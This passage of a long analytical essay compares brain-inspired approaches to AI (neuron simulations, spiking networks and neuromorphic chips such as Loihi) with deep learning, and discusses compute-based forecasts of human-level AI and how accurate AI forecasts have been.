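People who wanted to copy the brain also disagreed about what a copy had to include. On 23 November 2009, five days after IBM presented its cat-scale simulation, Henry Markram sent IBM a letter of complaint. Burt (2009), in *Rival Scientist Calls IBM Cat Brain Simulation a Scam*, quotes him as saying that the simulation was "light years away from a cat brain" and less complex than an ant's brain. Markram objected to Modha's use of point neurons, writing that anyone with a big enough computer could simulate a billion interacting points. According to Popular Science's *Rat Brain Modelers Denounce IBM's Cat Brain Simulation*, he claimed that his own group could do it immediately, but that it would be "a complete waste of time".

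Modha told journalists that he had made a cat-scale simulation, not a cat brain. His defenders praised the computing. Ben Chandler, who worked on a rival SyNAPSE team, was impressed that IBM had spread the network so evenly that its processors' workloads differed by only 0.3%. Both sides had a point, because Modha had solved a supercomputing problem and Markram was judging the work as neuroscience.

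Their disagreement about neurons was harder to settle. Terrence Sejnowski wrote in Scientific American that physicists and engineers tend to see how simple a neuron is, while biologists see how complex it is. A simple model may leave out something essential, but a realistic one needs almost endless detail, much of it unknown. He suggested comparing the two models to see how much function the simpler one lost. James Olds, another neuroscientist, told IEEE Spectrum that nobody knew what the basic unit of a brain model should be. Markram thought it was the neuron, but it might be the ion channel or the tiny spines on which synapses sit. Olds thought finding the right unit would take a general theory of cognition, which neuroscience did not have.

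"Copy the brain" therefore described several approaches that needed very different amounts of computing power. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, detailed neurons need about 10,000 times as much as simple ones. At the rate supercomputers were improving, Markram's detailed neurons would become feasible about 13 years later than Modha's simple ones, even if everything else went well. A forecaster who believed Markram's criticism had to expect Modha's approach to fail, and couldn't count the two projects as independent support for the same idea.

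The disagreement also made the general idea hard to refute, because the builder of a simulation that does nothing intelligent can always say it needed more detail. But by Markram's standard, deep learning should have been the least promising approach. In an excerpt from his book in Scientific American, Sebastian Seung ranked Blue Brain's neurons as the most realistic, Modha's as second, and the simple unit that adds up weighted inputs, which is essentially the unit of deep learning, as last. He noted that this unit approximates many real neurons well but fails badly for some.

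### What deep learning took from the brain

Deep learning has borrowed ideas from neuroscience, and two findings about cats' vision have contributed far more to AI than the cat-scale simulation did. In 1962 the neurophysiologists David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel described two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats. Simple cells respond to a feature, such as an edge, in one small part of the scene, called the cell's receptive field. Complex cells combine the outputs of neighbouring simple cells, so they still respond if the edge moves a little. In a convolutional network, the small filters act like simple cells, and a pooling step that combines neighbouring results acts like complex cells.

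The table draws on LeCun's slides and two recent surveys, *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) and *NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026).

| Feature of the brain | In most deep networks |
|---|---|
| Learning changes the strength of connections | Kept, as adjustable weights |
| Visual areas process a scene in stages | Kept, as layers |
| Early visual cells have small receptive fields | Kept in convolutional networks |
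| Rewards guide learning | Kept in reinforcement learning |
| Neurons communicate by spikes | Dropped |
| Neurons have branches and ion channels | Dropped |
| A neuron either excites others or inhibits them | Dropped; one unit can do both |
| Later areas send many signals back to earlier ones | Mostly dropped |
| Learning continues throughout life | Mostly dropped; weights stay fixed after training |

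Some of the resemblances are weaker than they look. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, use a mechanism called attention, which sets how much each earlier word affects the prediction of the next. Fellous and colleagues liken it to the way context changes the cortex's response to what a person sees, but concede that the artificial version is "rather abstract". Engineers developed attention to improve machine translation. In reinforcement learning, computer scientists borrowed from the psychology of animal learning, and neuroscientists later used the resulting mathematics to explain the release of dopamine, which seems to signal the difference between expected and actual reward.

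Deep learning's most important part, backpropagation, has no known counterpart in the brain. It sends errors backwards through the same weights that carried signals forwards, but synapses generally work in one direction. To do the same, the brain would need a second set of connections with exactly matching strengths, and Etter reports no evidence of one. Researchers have since found that the match need not be exact. In a method called feedback alignment, errors travel back through fixed random weights, and the forward weights adjust until those errors become useful. The brain might therefore do something related. But researchers adopted backpropagation because it worked, and it is still the best method for training deep networks.

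Researchers have also added some of the missing biology to artificial networks. Etter describes networks in which each unit either excites or inhibits, as real neurons do. With the right adjustments, these networks train as efficiently as ordinary ones, so deep learning lost no training efficiency by ignoring this rule.

This history is therefore evidence against copying the brain's details before anyone knows what they do, but not against taking ideas from it. Some neuromorphic engineers now agree. Tobi Delbruck of ETH Zurich, who has spent his career on brain-inspired sensors and chips, wrote in a personal statement published by Fellous and colleagues that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back". He explained that engineers could keep designing and manufacturing ever more complex digital chips. His remark carries weight because he had good reason to defend the older approach.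 He still sees uses for ideas from the brain, such as analogue circuits near sensors, and expects phones and robots to save power by computing only when something changes.

### How far likeness should move a forecast

Etter writes that most breakthroughs in AI were "somewhat inspired" by the brain, but also that there is a "long history of unsuccessful attempts" to use neuroscience in AI. A forecaster needs both facts. An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose researchers propose 100 approaches to AI, of which 5 will succeed and 95 will fail. Suppose also that 4 of the successes and 57 of the failures resemble the brain in some way. The chance that an approach resembling the brain will succeed is then

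$$\frac{4}{4+57} \approx 6.6\%$$

compared with 5% for approaches in general. Someone who looked only at the successes would see that 80% of them resembled the brain and might take this for strong evidence. It would be strong evidence if failures rarely resembled the brain. With 10 such failures instead of 57, the chance would be 4 in 14, or 29%.

The 61 brain-like approaches can be split further, again with invented numbers:

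| Type of approach | Succeed | Fail | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All approaches | 5 | 95 | 5% |
| Resembles the brain in any way | 4 | 57 | 6.6% |
| Borrows a few principles | 3 | 27 | 10% |
| Copies the brain in detail | 1 | 30 | 3.2% |

On these numbers, borrowing principles doubles the chance of success and copying detail lowers it. Nobody knows the real figures. Failed approaches are hard to count because people seldom write about them, which probably makes likeness to the brain look like a better sign than it is. Etter suggests that failures often reflect how little researchers understand the biology. This may well be true, but it gives a forecaster reason to expect the next attempt to do better only if that understanding has improved.

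### The brain as a yardstick for computing power

Other forecasters used the brain to estimate how much computing power AI would need, without proposing to copy it. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, whose work computer vision programs could partly reproduce. In an extract from his book, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, he reckons that the retina checks about a million points for edges or movement, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each check, so matching the retina takes

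$$10^6 \times 10 \times 100 = 10^9$$

instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times larger than the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ for the whole brain.

Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, describes how his estimates of the brain's computing speed changed. In 1974 he estimated 10¹² operations a second and thought an Apollo-scale effort could build a computer that fast in about ten years. In the 1980s he raised the figure to 10¹³ and expected a $10,000 computer to reach it by 2020 or 2030. After raising it again to 10¹⁴, he expected a $1,000 computer of that speed by about 2030. Several supercomputers passed 10¹³ in the early 2000s without any sign of human-level AI.

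Moravec was good at predicting hardware. Nvidia's H100 performs up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in AI, ten times his last estimate for the brain. But he had estimated only the computing power needed to run a mind, not to train one. A computer matching his estimate of 10¹⁴ operations a second would have needed about 95 years to train GPT-3.

In a 2020 report for the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train human-level AI. She based her estimates on several quantities from biology, which she called anchors. One was based on the computing power of a human brain, and another on all the computation done by animals' nervous systems during evolution, about 10⁴⁵ operations. She weighted the anchors, then estimated when developers could afford that much computation as budgets grew, chips got cheaper and algorithms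 improved. According to *Biological Anchors*, a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, she put the chance of human-level AI at 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, attacked this whole way of forecasting in his 2021 essay, written as arguments with imaginary versions of Moravec, Open Philanthropy and others. He observed that the brain runs on 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He argued that they also use computation differently, so the amount of computation the brain does is no better a guide. In his view, the amount AI needs depends on how much its designers know, which nobody can plot on a graph. He expected estimates of that amount based on biology to be too high, because knowledge accumulates.

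The comparison with watts goes a little too far. Unlike its power supply, the computation used to train a deep network predicts the network's error, as OpenAI researchers found in 2020. Cotra was therefore measuring a relevant quantity, though it remained unclear why the brain should indicate how much computation AI would need.

In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander judges that Cotra's median is no longer plausible, since most current forecasts run from the late 2020s to the 2040s. He credits Cotra with seeing that AI would improve mainly through more computing power, but finds that her largest error was in the rate of algorithmic progress. She had relied mainly on a study which found that the computation needed to match AlexNet had halved about every 16 months, and she assumed somewhat slower progress, about 30% a year. Alexander uses later data that put the rate at about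 200% a year. The AlexNet study probably showed slower progress because AlexNet's task had become easy, which left less room for improvement.

Together with smaller errors in the same direction, this meant that effective computing power, which counts both more computation and better use of it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. Alexander estimates that human-level AI needs about 12 orders of magnitude more effective computing power than was available in 2020. That increase would take about 22 years at the slower rate and 12 at the faster one.

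The biology mattered less than either side had expected. Alexander reports that the forecast would barely change if its only anchor were a human brain working on tasks of hours to days. Yudkowsky was right that growing knowledge would upset the estimate, and right to expect AI before 2050. But he also expected researchers to replace deep learning with something new if it was slow to produce results, and so far they have kept improving it. A reply to Alexander, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that the computation required was always the hard part and that Cotra got it badly wrong. It adds that the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo improved on her model mainly by replacing the biological anchors with his own estimates.

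Forecasts have kept moving earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that a company would value more than its entire human software engineering staff from late 2029 to mid-2028. Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) that the software forecasts she had made in January felt "much too conservative" a month later.

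### The case for brain-like AI today

Today's advocates can reply that the failed programmes copied the wrong features of the brain. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who works on AI safety, makes this case in *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022). He argues that about 96% of the brain by volume starts out knowing almost nothing and learns during life, guided by older regions that supply drives and rewards. Engineers would need to discover the learning algorithm and the general form of the rewards, but could ignore most of the biology of neurons. On this view, neither Blue Brain nor a spiking chip without a good learning algorithm was a test of brain-like AI.

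Byrnes can also point to a large gap in data efficiency. A child hears perhaps 100 million words by the early teens, while DeepMind's 70-billion-weight language model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, about 14,000 times as many. Children also learn by seeing, touching and moving, so this comparison overstates the gap, but the gap is big enough to suggest that the brain uses some method that deep learning lacks.

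Fellous and colleagues list other abilities that AI could borrow. People keep learning all their lives without losing most of what they knew, whereas a language model tends to get worse at old tasks when it trains on new ones. Delbruck notes that the most capable home robot on sale is still a vacuum cleaner. Fellous and colleagues also want anyone who borrows a brain structure to start with a definite idea of what it does, rather than copy it "for its own sake". This answers LeCun's main objection.

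The argument that general intelligence needs a body because every agreed example has one is less convincing. Before the Wright brothers, the same reasoning would have suggested that powered flight needs flapping wings, because every animal that could do it flapped. Several supposed obstacles have also mattered less than critics expected. In 2025 some argued that AI agents could not do significant jobs without continual learning or another major change in design. In July 2026, Wiblin reported in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that the best models often completed software tasks that take a person 12 to 24 hours. As far as he could tell, developers had made no progress on continual learning and had just used more data, computation and reinforcement learning. Models still struggled with messier work such as running a shop, so the missing abilities may matter more there.

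This history doesn't refute Byrnes's argument, because nobody has yet built the algorithm he describes. For the same reason, the argument gives forecasters little evidence until someone shows part of such an algorithm beating ordinary deep learning on the same test.

### The bitter lesson

Rich Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, gave a general reason to doubt designs based on ideas about how minds work. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that use growing computing power had beaten methods that build in human knowledge. Chess programs designed to capture how masters think lost to programs that relied on massive search. Speech recognition systems built on rules about words and the vocal tract lost to systems that learned statistically from recorded speech. Building in knowledge helps at first, Sutton wrote, but later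 holds progress back. He wanted researchers to build in only the ability to search and learn, and let the machine discover the rest.

Most of Sutton's examples concern human expertise, but his argument extends to the brain. A designer who fixes the type of neuron and the wiring in advance assumes that those details matter, when training on data can show whether they do. Learning from data has partly replaced even convolution, the best idea that deep learning took from the visual cortex. Since 2020, researchers have shown that transformers with much less built-in knowledge of images can match or beat convolutional networks, given enough training data.

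The lesson has limits as a forecasting rule. It would not have ruled out Blue Brain, which used one of the world's fastest computers and could always have used a bigger one, so a forecaster also has to ask what improves with more computation besides the size of the model. Forecasters can't use the lesson to predict dates, either. Convolution helped greatly for decades before researchers had enough data to do without it.

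Progress also still depends heavily on human ideas. In the figures Alexander uses, better algorithms multiply effective computing power by 3.0 a year and additional computation multiplies it by 3.6, so the two contribute almost equally. Sutton's followers also disagree about which methods his lesson favours. Many of them see large language models as its best example, but Sutton said in 2025 that they depend too heavily on text written by people and that machines should learn from their own experience, as animals do.

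## Did deep learning win on merit or because it suited existing chips?

Sutton's lesson favours methods that can use growing computing power, but researchers can only use the computers that exist. In 2012 they could buy cheap, fast chips for multiplying matrices, but nobody sold an equivalent for spiking neural networks. Deep learning may therefore have won partly because chips that suited it were already on sale.

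### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) coined the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. A new idea needs many things to go right at once, so a good one can look like a failure if no suitable machine exists.

Hooker's first example is Charles Babbage, who designed a programmable computer in 1837. He never built it, partly because he couldn't get parts made precisely enough. Engineers rediscovered its main ideas about a century later, when electronic components made such a machine practical.

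Neural networks are the most important example. Researchers had backpropagation and convolutional networks by 1989, but most of the field took them seriously only decades later. Hooker blames the CPU, which handled large matrix multiplications badly. Some companies and universities built parallel computers in the 1980s and 1990s, but many were designed for logic programs, and the few neural network chips had too few buyers to pay for improved versions. Software also held neural networks back, because most AI students learned LISP and Prolog, languages that made logical rules easy to write and neural networks awkward to write.

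A later case is the capsule network, designed to fix weaknesses of convolutional networks such as their trouble with rotated objects. In 2019 two Google researchers, Paul Barham and Michael Isard, reported that capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but very badly on GPUs and TPUs, which chip makers had tuned for matrix multiplication. Developing a new chip takes two or three years and costs $30 million to $80 million, so few companies will make one for an unproven idea. Yazdanbakhsh (2025) points out in *Beyond Moore's Law* that the hardware lottery can also speed up progress, because it concentrates effort on ideas that researchers can try right away, as it did with AlexNet.

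If Hooker's argument applies here, spiking networks in 2012, like neural networks in 1990, were a sound idea without suitable hardware. Hooker doesn't go that far. She lists neuromorphic computing among the risky directions that struggle to get funding, and concedes that it is hard to know how an idea would have done on different hardware.

### Spiking networks trained on GPUs

A GPU may run a spiking network slowly, but it can compute the same answers as a neuromorphic chip. Researchers have therefore been able to measure how accurate spiking networks are since surrogate gradients arrived, without waiting for better hardware.

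The gap on photographs has become fairly small. In 2025 a group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences reached 86.2% on ImageNet with a spiking transformer of 173 million weights, counting only the network's first guess. The best ordinary networks had reached about 91% by 2022, with around 2 billion weights and far more training images. The group got this close partly by making the units less like neurons during training. The units sent each other whole numbers, which the program turned into series of spikes only when it ran the finished network.

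The gap is much wider for language. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, 2026) describes SpikeGPT as the first fully spiking model that generates text. Its larger version has 216 million weights, about 1/800 as many as GPT-3. Patel and Singh estimate that the largest spiking language models are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the models in everyday use.

SpikingBrain, which another group at the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented in 2025, is an exception in size, with versions of 7 billion and 76 billion weights. But its builders started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, and trained it further on GPUs. Most of its knowledge therefore came from conventional deep learning, and much of its speed on long texts comes from a form of attention that needs less computation, rather than from spikes.

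These results count against the idea that spiking networks were better all along and only lacked suitable hardware. With a working training method, they have approached the accuracy of ordinary networks on some tasks but have not overtaken them. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because spiking networks are slower to train on GPUs, so researchers could run fewer and smaller experiments. Accuracy on a GPU also doesn't measure how much energy a spiking network would save on a chip designed for it.

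### What Intel measured on Loihi

Intel released its Loihi chip to outside researchers in March 2018, and more than 100 groups joined the programme. *Advancing Neuromorphic Computing With Loihi* (Davies, Wild and colleagues, 2021) collected the results and compared Loihi with conventional chips that reached about the same accuracy. For deep learning, it reported "modest if any benefit" on feedforward networks, in which signals travel only from input to output. Davies, Wild and colleagues worked for Intel and had an incentive to make Loihi look good, which makes this finding more convincing.

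Most of these networks were ordinary ones that researchers had converted by replacing each unit's output with a firing rate. Firing rates take time to convey a value, since a neuron that can spike once per step needs 15 steps to distinguish 16 levels of output and 255 to distinguish 256. Small converted networks took about as long to run as they did on conventional hardware and used as little as a hundredth of the energy. Large ones took much longer, because deeper networks need more steps and because spikes congested the links between chips.

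Davies and colleagues also report that one synaptic event on Loihi uses more energy than one multiplication and addition on a typical deep learning chip. Loihi needs extra circuits to keep track of which neurons connect to which, while a deep learning chip can stream blocks of numbers through in a fixed order. Loihi was designed for irregular spikes and still uses more energy per operation, so the advantage of regular arithmetic doesn't come only from the accident that GPUs already existed. To use less energy overall, a spiking chip has to do far fewer operations.

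Loihi did much better on networks that researchers had trained as spiking networks from the start, and on problems other than deep learning:

| Task | Compared with | Loihi's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising digits from a sequence of pixels | GPU, one image at a time | Energy × time 60,000 times lower |
| The same | GPU, many images at once | Energy × time 37 times lower |
| Steering a robot | Small GPU | Energy × time 83 times lower |
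| Finding the shortest path through a network | CPU | More than 100 times faster, except on the smallest networks |
| Filling a 20-by-20 grid so that no symbol repeats in a row or column | CPU | 44 times faster, 2,800 times less energy |
| Describing an image with as few features as possible | CPU | Up to 100,000 times faster, a million times less energy |

The shortest-path search shows why spikes can help. Each junction on a map becomes a neuron, and the delay on each connection stands for the length of a road. The program makes the neuron at the destination fire, and spikes spread outwards along every road at once. If one route has roads of length 3 and 4 and another has roads of length 2 and 6, the spike on the first route reaches the starting point after 7 steps and the spike on the second after 8, so the first route is shorter. A CPU has to work through the roads largely one after another.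 However, loading a map with a million junctions onto Loihi can take hours, so the method only saves time if someone searches the same map many times.

The size of these advantages depends heavily on the comparison. In the first two rows of the table, letting the GPU process many images at once cut Loihi's lead from 60,000-fold to 37-fold. Processing images this way is more useful to a data centre with thousands of users than to a robot, which has to react to each image as it arrives. In the last row, Loihi was compared with just one program on a desktop CPU, and Loihi's answers fell up to about 1% short of the best possible.

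The same caution applies to a memristor chip reported in 2026 as up to 478 times faster than Nvidia's A100 GPU. That figure is for the most favourable case, and the gain for a whole application depends on how much of its running time goes to the calculation the chip speeds up. If that calculation takes half the running time, even an infinitely fast chip would only double the overall speed.

### Machines with a billion neurons

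Spiking networks can now run on large neuromorphic machines. Hala Point, which Intel delivered to Sandia National Laboratories in the United States in 2024, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and 1.15 billion neurons. Darwin Monkey, a Chinese machine with 960 chips, has over 2 billion neurons and draws about 2,000 watts. *Neuromorphic computing at scale* (Kudithipudi, Schuman and colleagues, 2025) lists a SpiNNaker2 system with 5.2 billion neurons.

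As with TrueNorth, the neuron counts make these machines look closer to the brain's scale than they are. Loihi 2 has about 120 synapses per neuron and Darwin Monkey about 50, compared with 256 for TrueNorth and 10,000 for the cortex.

The measured results from these chips are more modest than their size suggests. In *DarwinWafer*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) joined 64 Chinese Darwin3 chips on a single disc of silicon, which avoids the slow links between separately packaged chips. The system has 150 million neurons, uses about 100 watts and spends 4.9 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per synaptic event, about a quarter of TrueNorth's figure. They used it to simulate the brains of a zebrafish and a mouse, and scored the match between real and simulated connectivity at 0.90 for the zebrafish and 0.65 for the mouse, where 1 means perfect agreement. These simulations don't measure how well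 the chips would do at AI.

Katti and colleagues list manufacturers' ratings of 6.4 trillion operations per second per watt for SpiNNaker2, 15 for Loihi 2 and 5.65 for Nvidia's H100 GPU. These are specifications, not measurements on a shared task, but even by these ratings Loihi 2 is less than three times as efficient as the H100, whereas DARPA had hoped to close an efficiency gap of a factor of a million to a billion.

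The most careful test on Loihi 2 used the finite element method, an engineering technique that divides an object into a mesh and calculates a value, such as temperature, at each point from the values at neighbouring points. Each point has only a few neighbours, so the equations are sparse. Theilman and Aimone (2025), in *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware*, gave each point 8 or 16 neurons. Spikes from half of these neurons raise the estimate, and spikes from the other half lower it. The connections between points encode the equations, and the network settles when the increases and decreases balance. An early version settled slightly off the right answer, so they made each neuron keep a running total of the remaining error and correct for it.

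On one Loihi 2 chip, with meshes of up to 967 points, the answers differed from a conventional program's by about 4% on average and 8% at most, probably because the chip stores numbers with low precision. The work also divided well among 32 chips. A standard method on a CPU was 10 to 20 times faster, though Theilman and Aimone estimate that the CPU used significantly more energy. The result is promising for a chip that was not designed for this job, but engineers often solve problems with millions of points, so it is not yet a reason to replace a CPU.

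### Always-on sensing

Neuromorphic hardware has succeeded most clearly in sensors. Cameras that record only changes in brightness descend directly from the silicon retina that Carver Mead's group built at Caltech, and by 2021 at least five companies were bringing them to market. Davies and colleagues call this by far the most tangible result of decades of work on analogue brain-like circuits.

A spiking chip suits such a camera because both are idle when nothing happens. If a security camera watches an empty corridor for 23 hours a day, an ordinary system analyses every frame, while an event-driven one does almost no work until something moves. BrainChip, an Australian company, sells designs for a spiking processor called Akida that runs on thousandths of a watt, and NASA has evaluated it for use in space. Researchers have flown a small drone that used a Loihi chip for both vision and control.

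These uses match what Mead promised about energy in 1990, but they need small networks. Neuromorphic chips also compete here with small, efficient chips that run ordinary deep networks, and those chips improve every year too.

### Why no neuromorphic chip runs a leading language model

Patel and Singh state that no current neuromorphic chip can run the largest language models. The main reason is limited memory. According to Intel's specification, the entire Hala Point machine holds 128 billion synapses. GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion weights and would not fit even if every synapse stored one. A model with a trillion weights would need about eight such machines.

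Neuromorphic chips hold so little because they keep memory beside the circuits that use it. This saves energy, but it requires memory that manufacturers can make on the same chip as logic circuits. Davies and colleagues estimate that ordinary memory chips (DRAM) cost about 100 times less per bit. GPUs can therefore store a large model cheaply in DRAM and fetch the weights as needed. Davies and colleagues concluded that cost would limit neuromorphic chips to small problems and expensive niches unless someone invents a cheaper memory.

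A language model also has to store information about all the text it has read so far. A typical model with 70 billion weights needs up to 43 gigabytes to do this for a text of 128,000 tokens. And a data centre saves money by serving many users at once, which neuromorphic systems can't yet do on a large scale.

The difference in memory cost is partly luck. The chip industry has spent decades optimising its factories for computers that keep memory and processor apart, and might have made better combined chips had it invested in them. But a DRAM cell is also smaller than a cell of the memory used beside logic circuits. Memristors and similar devices could shrink that difference, and engineers have worked on them since HRL's work on SyNAPSE. According to *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* (2026), fully analogue chips that compute with such devices are mostly still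 laboratory prototypes, because the devices differ from one another and their stored values drift.

### The case for a comeback

People in neuromorphic computing think the field's problems are becoming easier to solve. In *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, Muir and Sheik (2025) acknowledge "several false starts" but expect widespread commercial use. They argue that anyone can now train deep spiking networks with standard tools, and that digital designs have made the chips easier to use than older analogue ones. Both advances brought the field closer to mainstream computing.

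Kudithipudi and colleagues, who include Steve Furber, write that neuromorphic computing is waiting for its own "AlexNet moment". AlexNet needed only two GPUs, they note, so the neuromorphic breakthrough might also come from a small machine. That hope is reasonable, but it makes lack of hardware a weaker excuse for the absence of a breakthrough, because researchers have had small neuromorphic machines at least since Intel released Loihi.

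Market forecasts give little guidance. Kudithipudi and colleagues cite one that put sales of neuromorphic chips at $557 million by 2026. The consultancy Yole counted $28 million in 2024, including sensors, and expected $822 million by 2029. For both the first forecast and Yole's count to be right, sales would have to grow about 20-fold from 2024 to 2026.

The best argument for a comeback is that deep learning may run short of energy. Patel and Singh cite the International Energy Agency's projection that data centres will use about 950 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, nearly twice as much as in 2025. Katti and colleagues cite a much higher projection, in which moving data in the world's computers takes 10²⁰ joules a year by about 2035. That is almost 30 times the agency's figure for all data centres in 2030, so it looks like another trend extrapolated too far. But both projections point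 to a real problem, and moving data is a large part of it. Fetching 64 bits from DRAM takes roughly 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, while a calculation on the chip takes only a few.

By those figures, fetching one 16-bit weight takes about 325 to 650 picojoules. For a single user, that is far more energy than the arithmetic takes, but if a GPU uses the weight for 100 users at once, the fetch takes only 3 to 7 picojoules per user. Large data centres can therefore avoid much of the energy waste that neuromorphic designers want to eliminate, though they must still read each user's own stored text separately. A phone or a robot with one user can't share fetches this way, which is another reason to expect neuromorphic chips to succeed there first.

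Scarce energy would also help designs that don't use spikes. IBM's NorthPole, which keeps memory close to the arithmetic without spikes, is up to five times as energy-efficient as an H100 at recognising images. Patel and Singh think that adding simple processors to memory chips is one of the most promising ways to save energy on language models in the near term. Someone who expects energy to limit AI should therefore expect more computing close to memory, as Mead recommended, but not necessarily more spiking networks.

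### How much was luck?

Luck probably explains when deep learning won better than it explains why. Cireşan's group found in 2010 that a gaming card trained its networks 40 times faster than a CPU. If CPUs had kept doubling in speed every 18 to 24 months, they would have taken 8 to 11 years to match that card. Without video games, deep learning might have broken through around 2020 instead of 2012, or somewhat earlier if a company such as Google had paid for enough CPUs.

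Spiking networks would probably not have won in the meantime, because in 2012 they had neither a general training method nor a fast machine to run on. Conventional neural networks already had a general training method in 1990, though they too lacked a fast machine.

The luck of suiting existing chips widened deep learning's lead, because chip makers and researchers then spent years fitting GPUs and deep networks to each other. Theilman and Aimone say that deep networks have largely evolved to suit GPUs, so it is an open question whether neuromorphic chips can beat GPUs at running them. Comparisons today therefore exaggerate how much better deep learning was to begin with.

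Hooker also suspected in 2020 that deep learning had won because it suited existing hardware and was about to reach its limits. She compared making networks ever larger to building "a ladder to the moon". Six years later, much larger networks do software work that takes a person a day. If deep learning had won only because of convenient hardware, it could have stalled as its tasks became harder, but it has not stalled yet.

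Supporters of spiking networks can still argue that the networks need more time, because few people work on them and their software is young. Deep learning took 23 years to get from the first convolutional networks trained by backpropagation, in 1989, to AlexNet in 2012. The same wait from Loihi's release in 2018 would last until 2041.

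## How can one forecast which AI approach will dominate?

The contest between deep learning and brain-like machines suggests a procedure for forecasting which approach will dominate before the outcome is known. The forecaster first poses a question with a clear test and a date, then lists the rival approaches. Next, the forecaster looks at how often similar challengers have won and adjusts that figure for evidence about each approach.

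### How accurate AI forecasts have been

People have a poor record of predicting when AI will match human ability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) summarises a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 such predictions. The experts contradicted one another, and their predictions looked no different from those of non-experts. A large share predicted that human-level AI was 15 to 25 years away.

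Survey results have also swung back and forth. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom found a median date of 2040 for machines that could do most human professions. In a 2019 survey described in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), machine learning researchers put the date for human-level machines at 2060. In another large survey, the median moved from 2060 in 2022 to 2047 in 2023. These surveys defined their targets differently, which explains some of the movement.

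Forecasts of other technologies are not much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20-30 Year Horizon* (2018) cites a study in which 38% to 39% of technology forecasts for up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. Computing may be an exception. One group made forecasts in 1967 for the year 2000, and about 80% of those on computers and communications came true, compared with less than half in other fields.

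Recent forecasts are easier to score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 specialists and "superforecasters" (people with an excellent record on earlier questions) about future risks. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to four advances in AI that later happened, and specialists gave 24.6%. One of the four was a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, to which superforecasters gave 2.3%. If each advance counts as a yes-or-no question, the average Brier score on the four is 0.82 for superforecasters and 0.58 for specialists. Someone who answered 50% every time would have done better, scoring 0.25.

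The same people were too optimistic about machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not simply cautious about technology. Across all 38 questions with known answers, the typical individual did no better than assuming no change or extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was clearly more accurate than the typical individual's, but still did not beat extending the trend.

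Forecasting from trends also worked well in a one-year test. The research group Epoch AI analysed forecasts that 421 people made about AI in 2025. Their median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the actual best score was 40.7%. They were less accurate about effects outside the laboratory, expecting three leading AI companies to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion when the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

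The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review that grades its own predictions, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses since 2018. Most of the misses were errors of timing, and some had the right trend but the wrong company. In an earlier breakdown, the predictions scored 63% on research and 44% on hardware, though only eight were about hardware.

Forecasters also overestimate AI progress in some cases and underestimate it in others. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario of very rapid progress and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, according to Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026). By contrast, Ajeya Cotra's January forecasts for 2026 soon looked too conservative. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence (2026) that another forecast, that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal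 that year, seemed to have failed within months.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, concludes that the field has too few resolved forecasts to show whose probabilities to trust. Nearly all of this evidence is also about when AI will improve, and hardly anyone has scored forecasts of which approach will lead.

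### Writing the question

Two AI researchers, Jonathan Frankle and Sasha Rush, have bet on whether a "Transformer-like model" will still hold the best results on most language benchmarks on 1 January 2027. Their bet is an example of a usable forecasting question because it has a date and a test that neither man controls.

The bet's wording is still ambiguous. The 19 people who answered a similar question on the forecasting site Metaculus (2024) put the chance at 98%, while *Is attention all you need?*, a play-money market on the bet at Manifold, gave only 64%. Some of the difference may come from the date of each forecast or the lack of real money. The wording may also matter, since a Manifold trader asked about hybrids such as Jamba, which mix transformer layers with other kinds of layers. A better question would define in advance which hybrids count, for example by counting a model as a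 transformer if at least half its layers use attention.

Small changes in a question's wording can shift forecasts by decades. In the 2023 survey, researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

A forecasting question about deep learning on GPUs has a similar problem, because it combines a method with a chip. Google trained GoogLeNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2014, on ordinary CPUs. At the end of 2019, the best published result on ImageNet came from a network that Google had trained on its own TPU chips. A forecast that GPU-trained networks would lead ImageNet on those dates would have been wrong, even though deep learning did lead.

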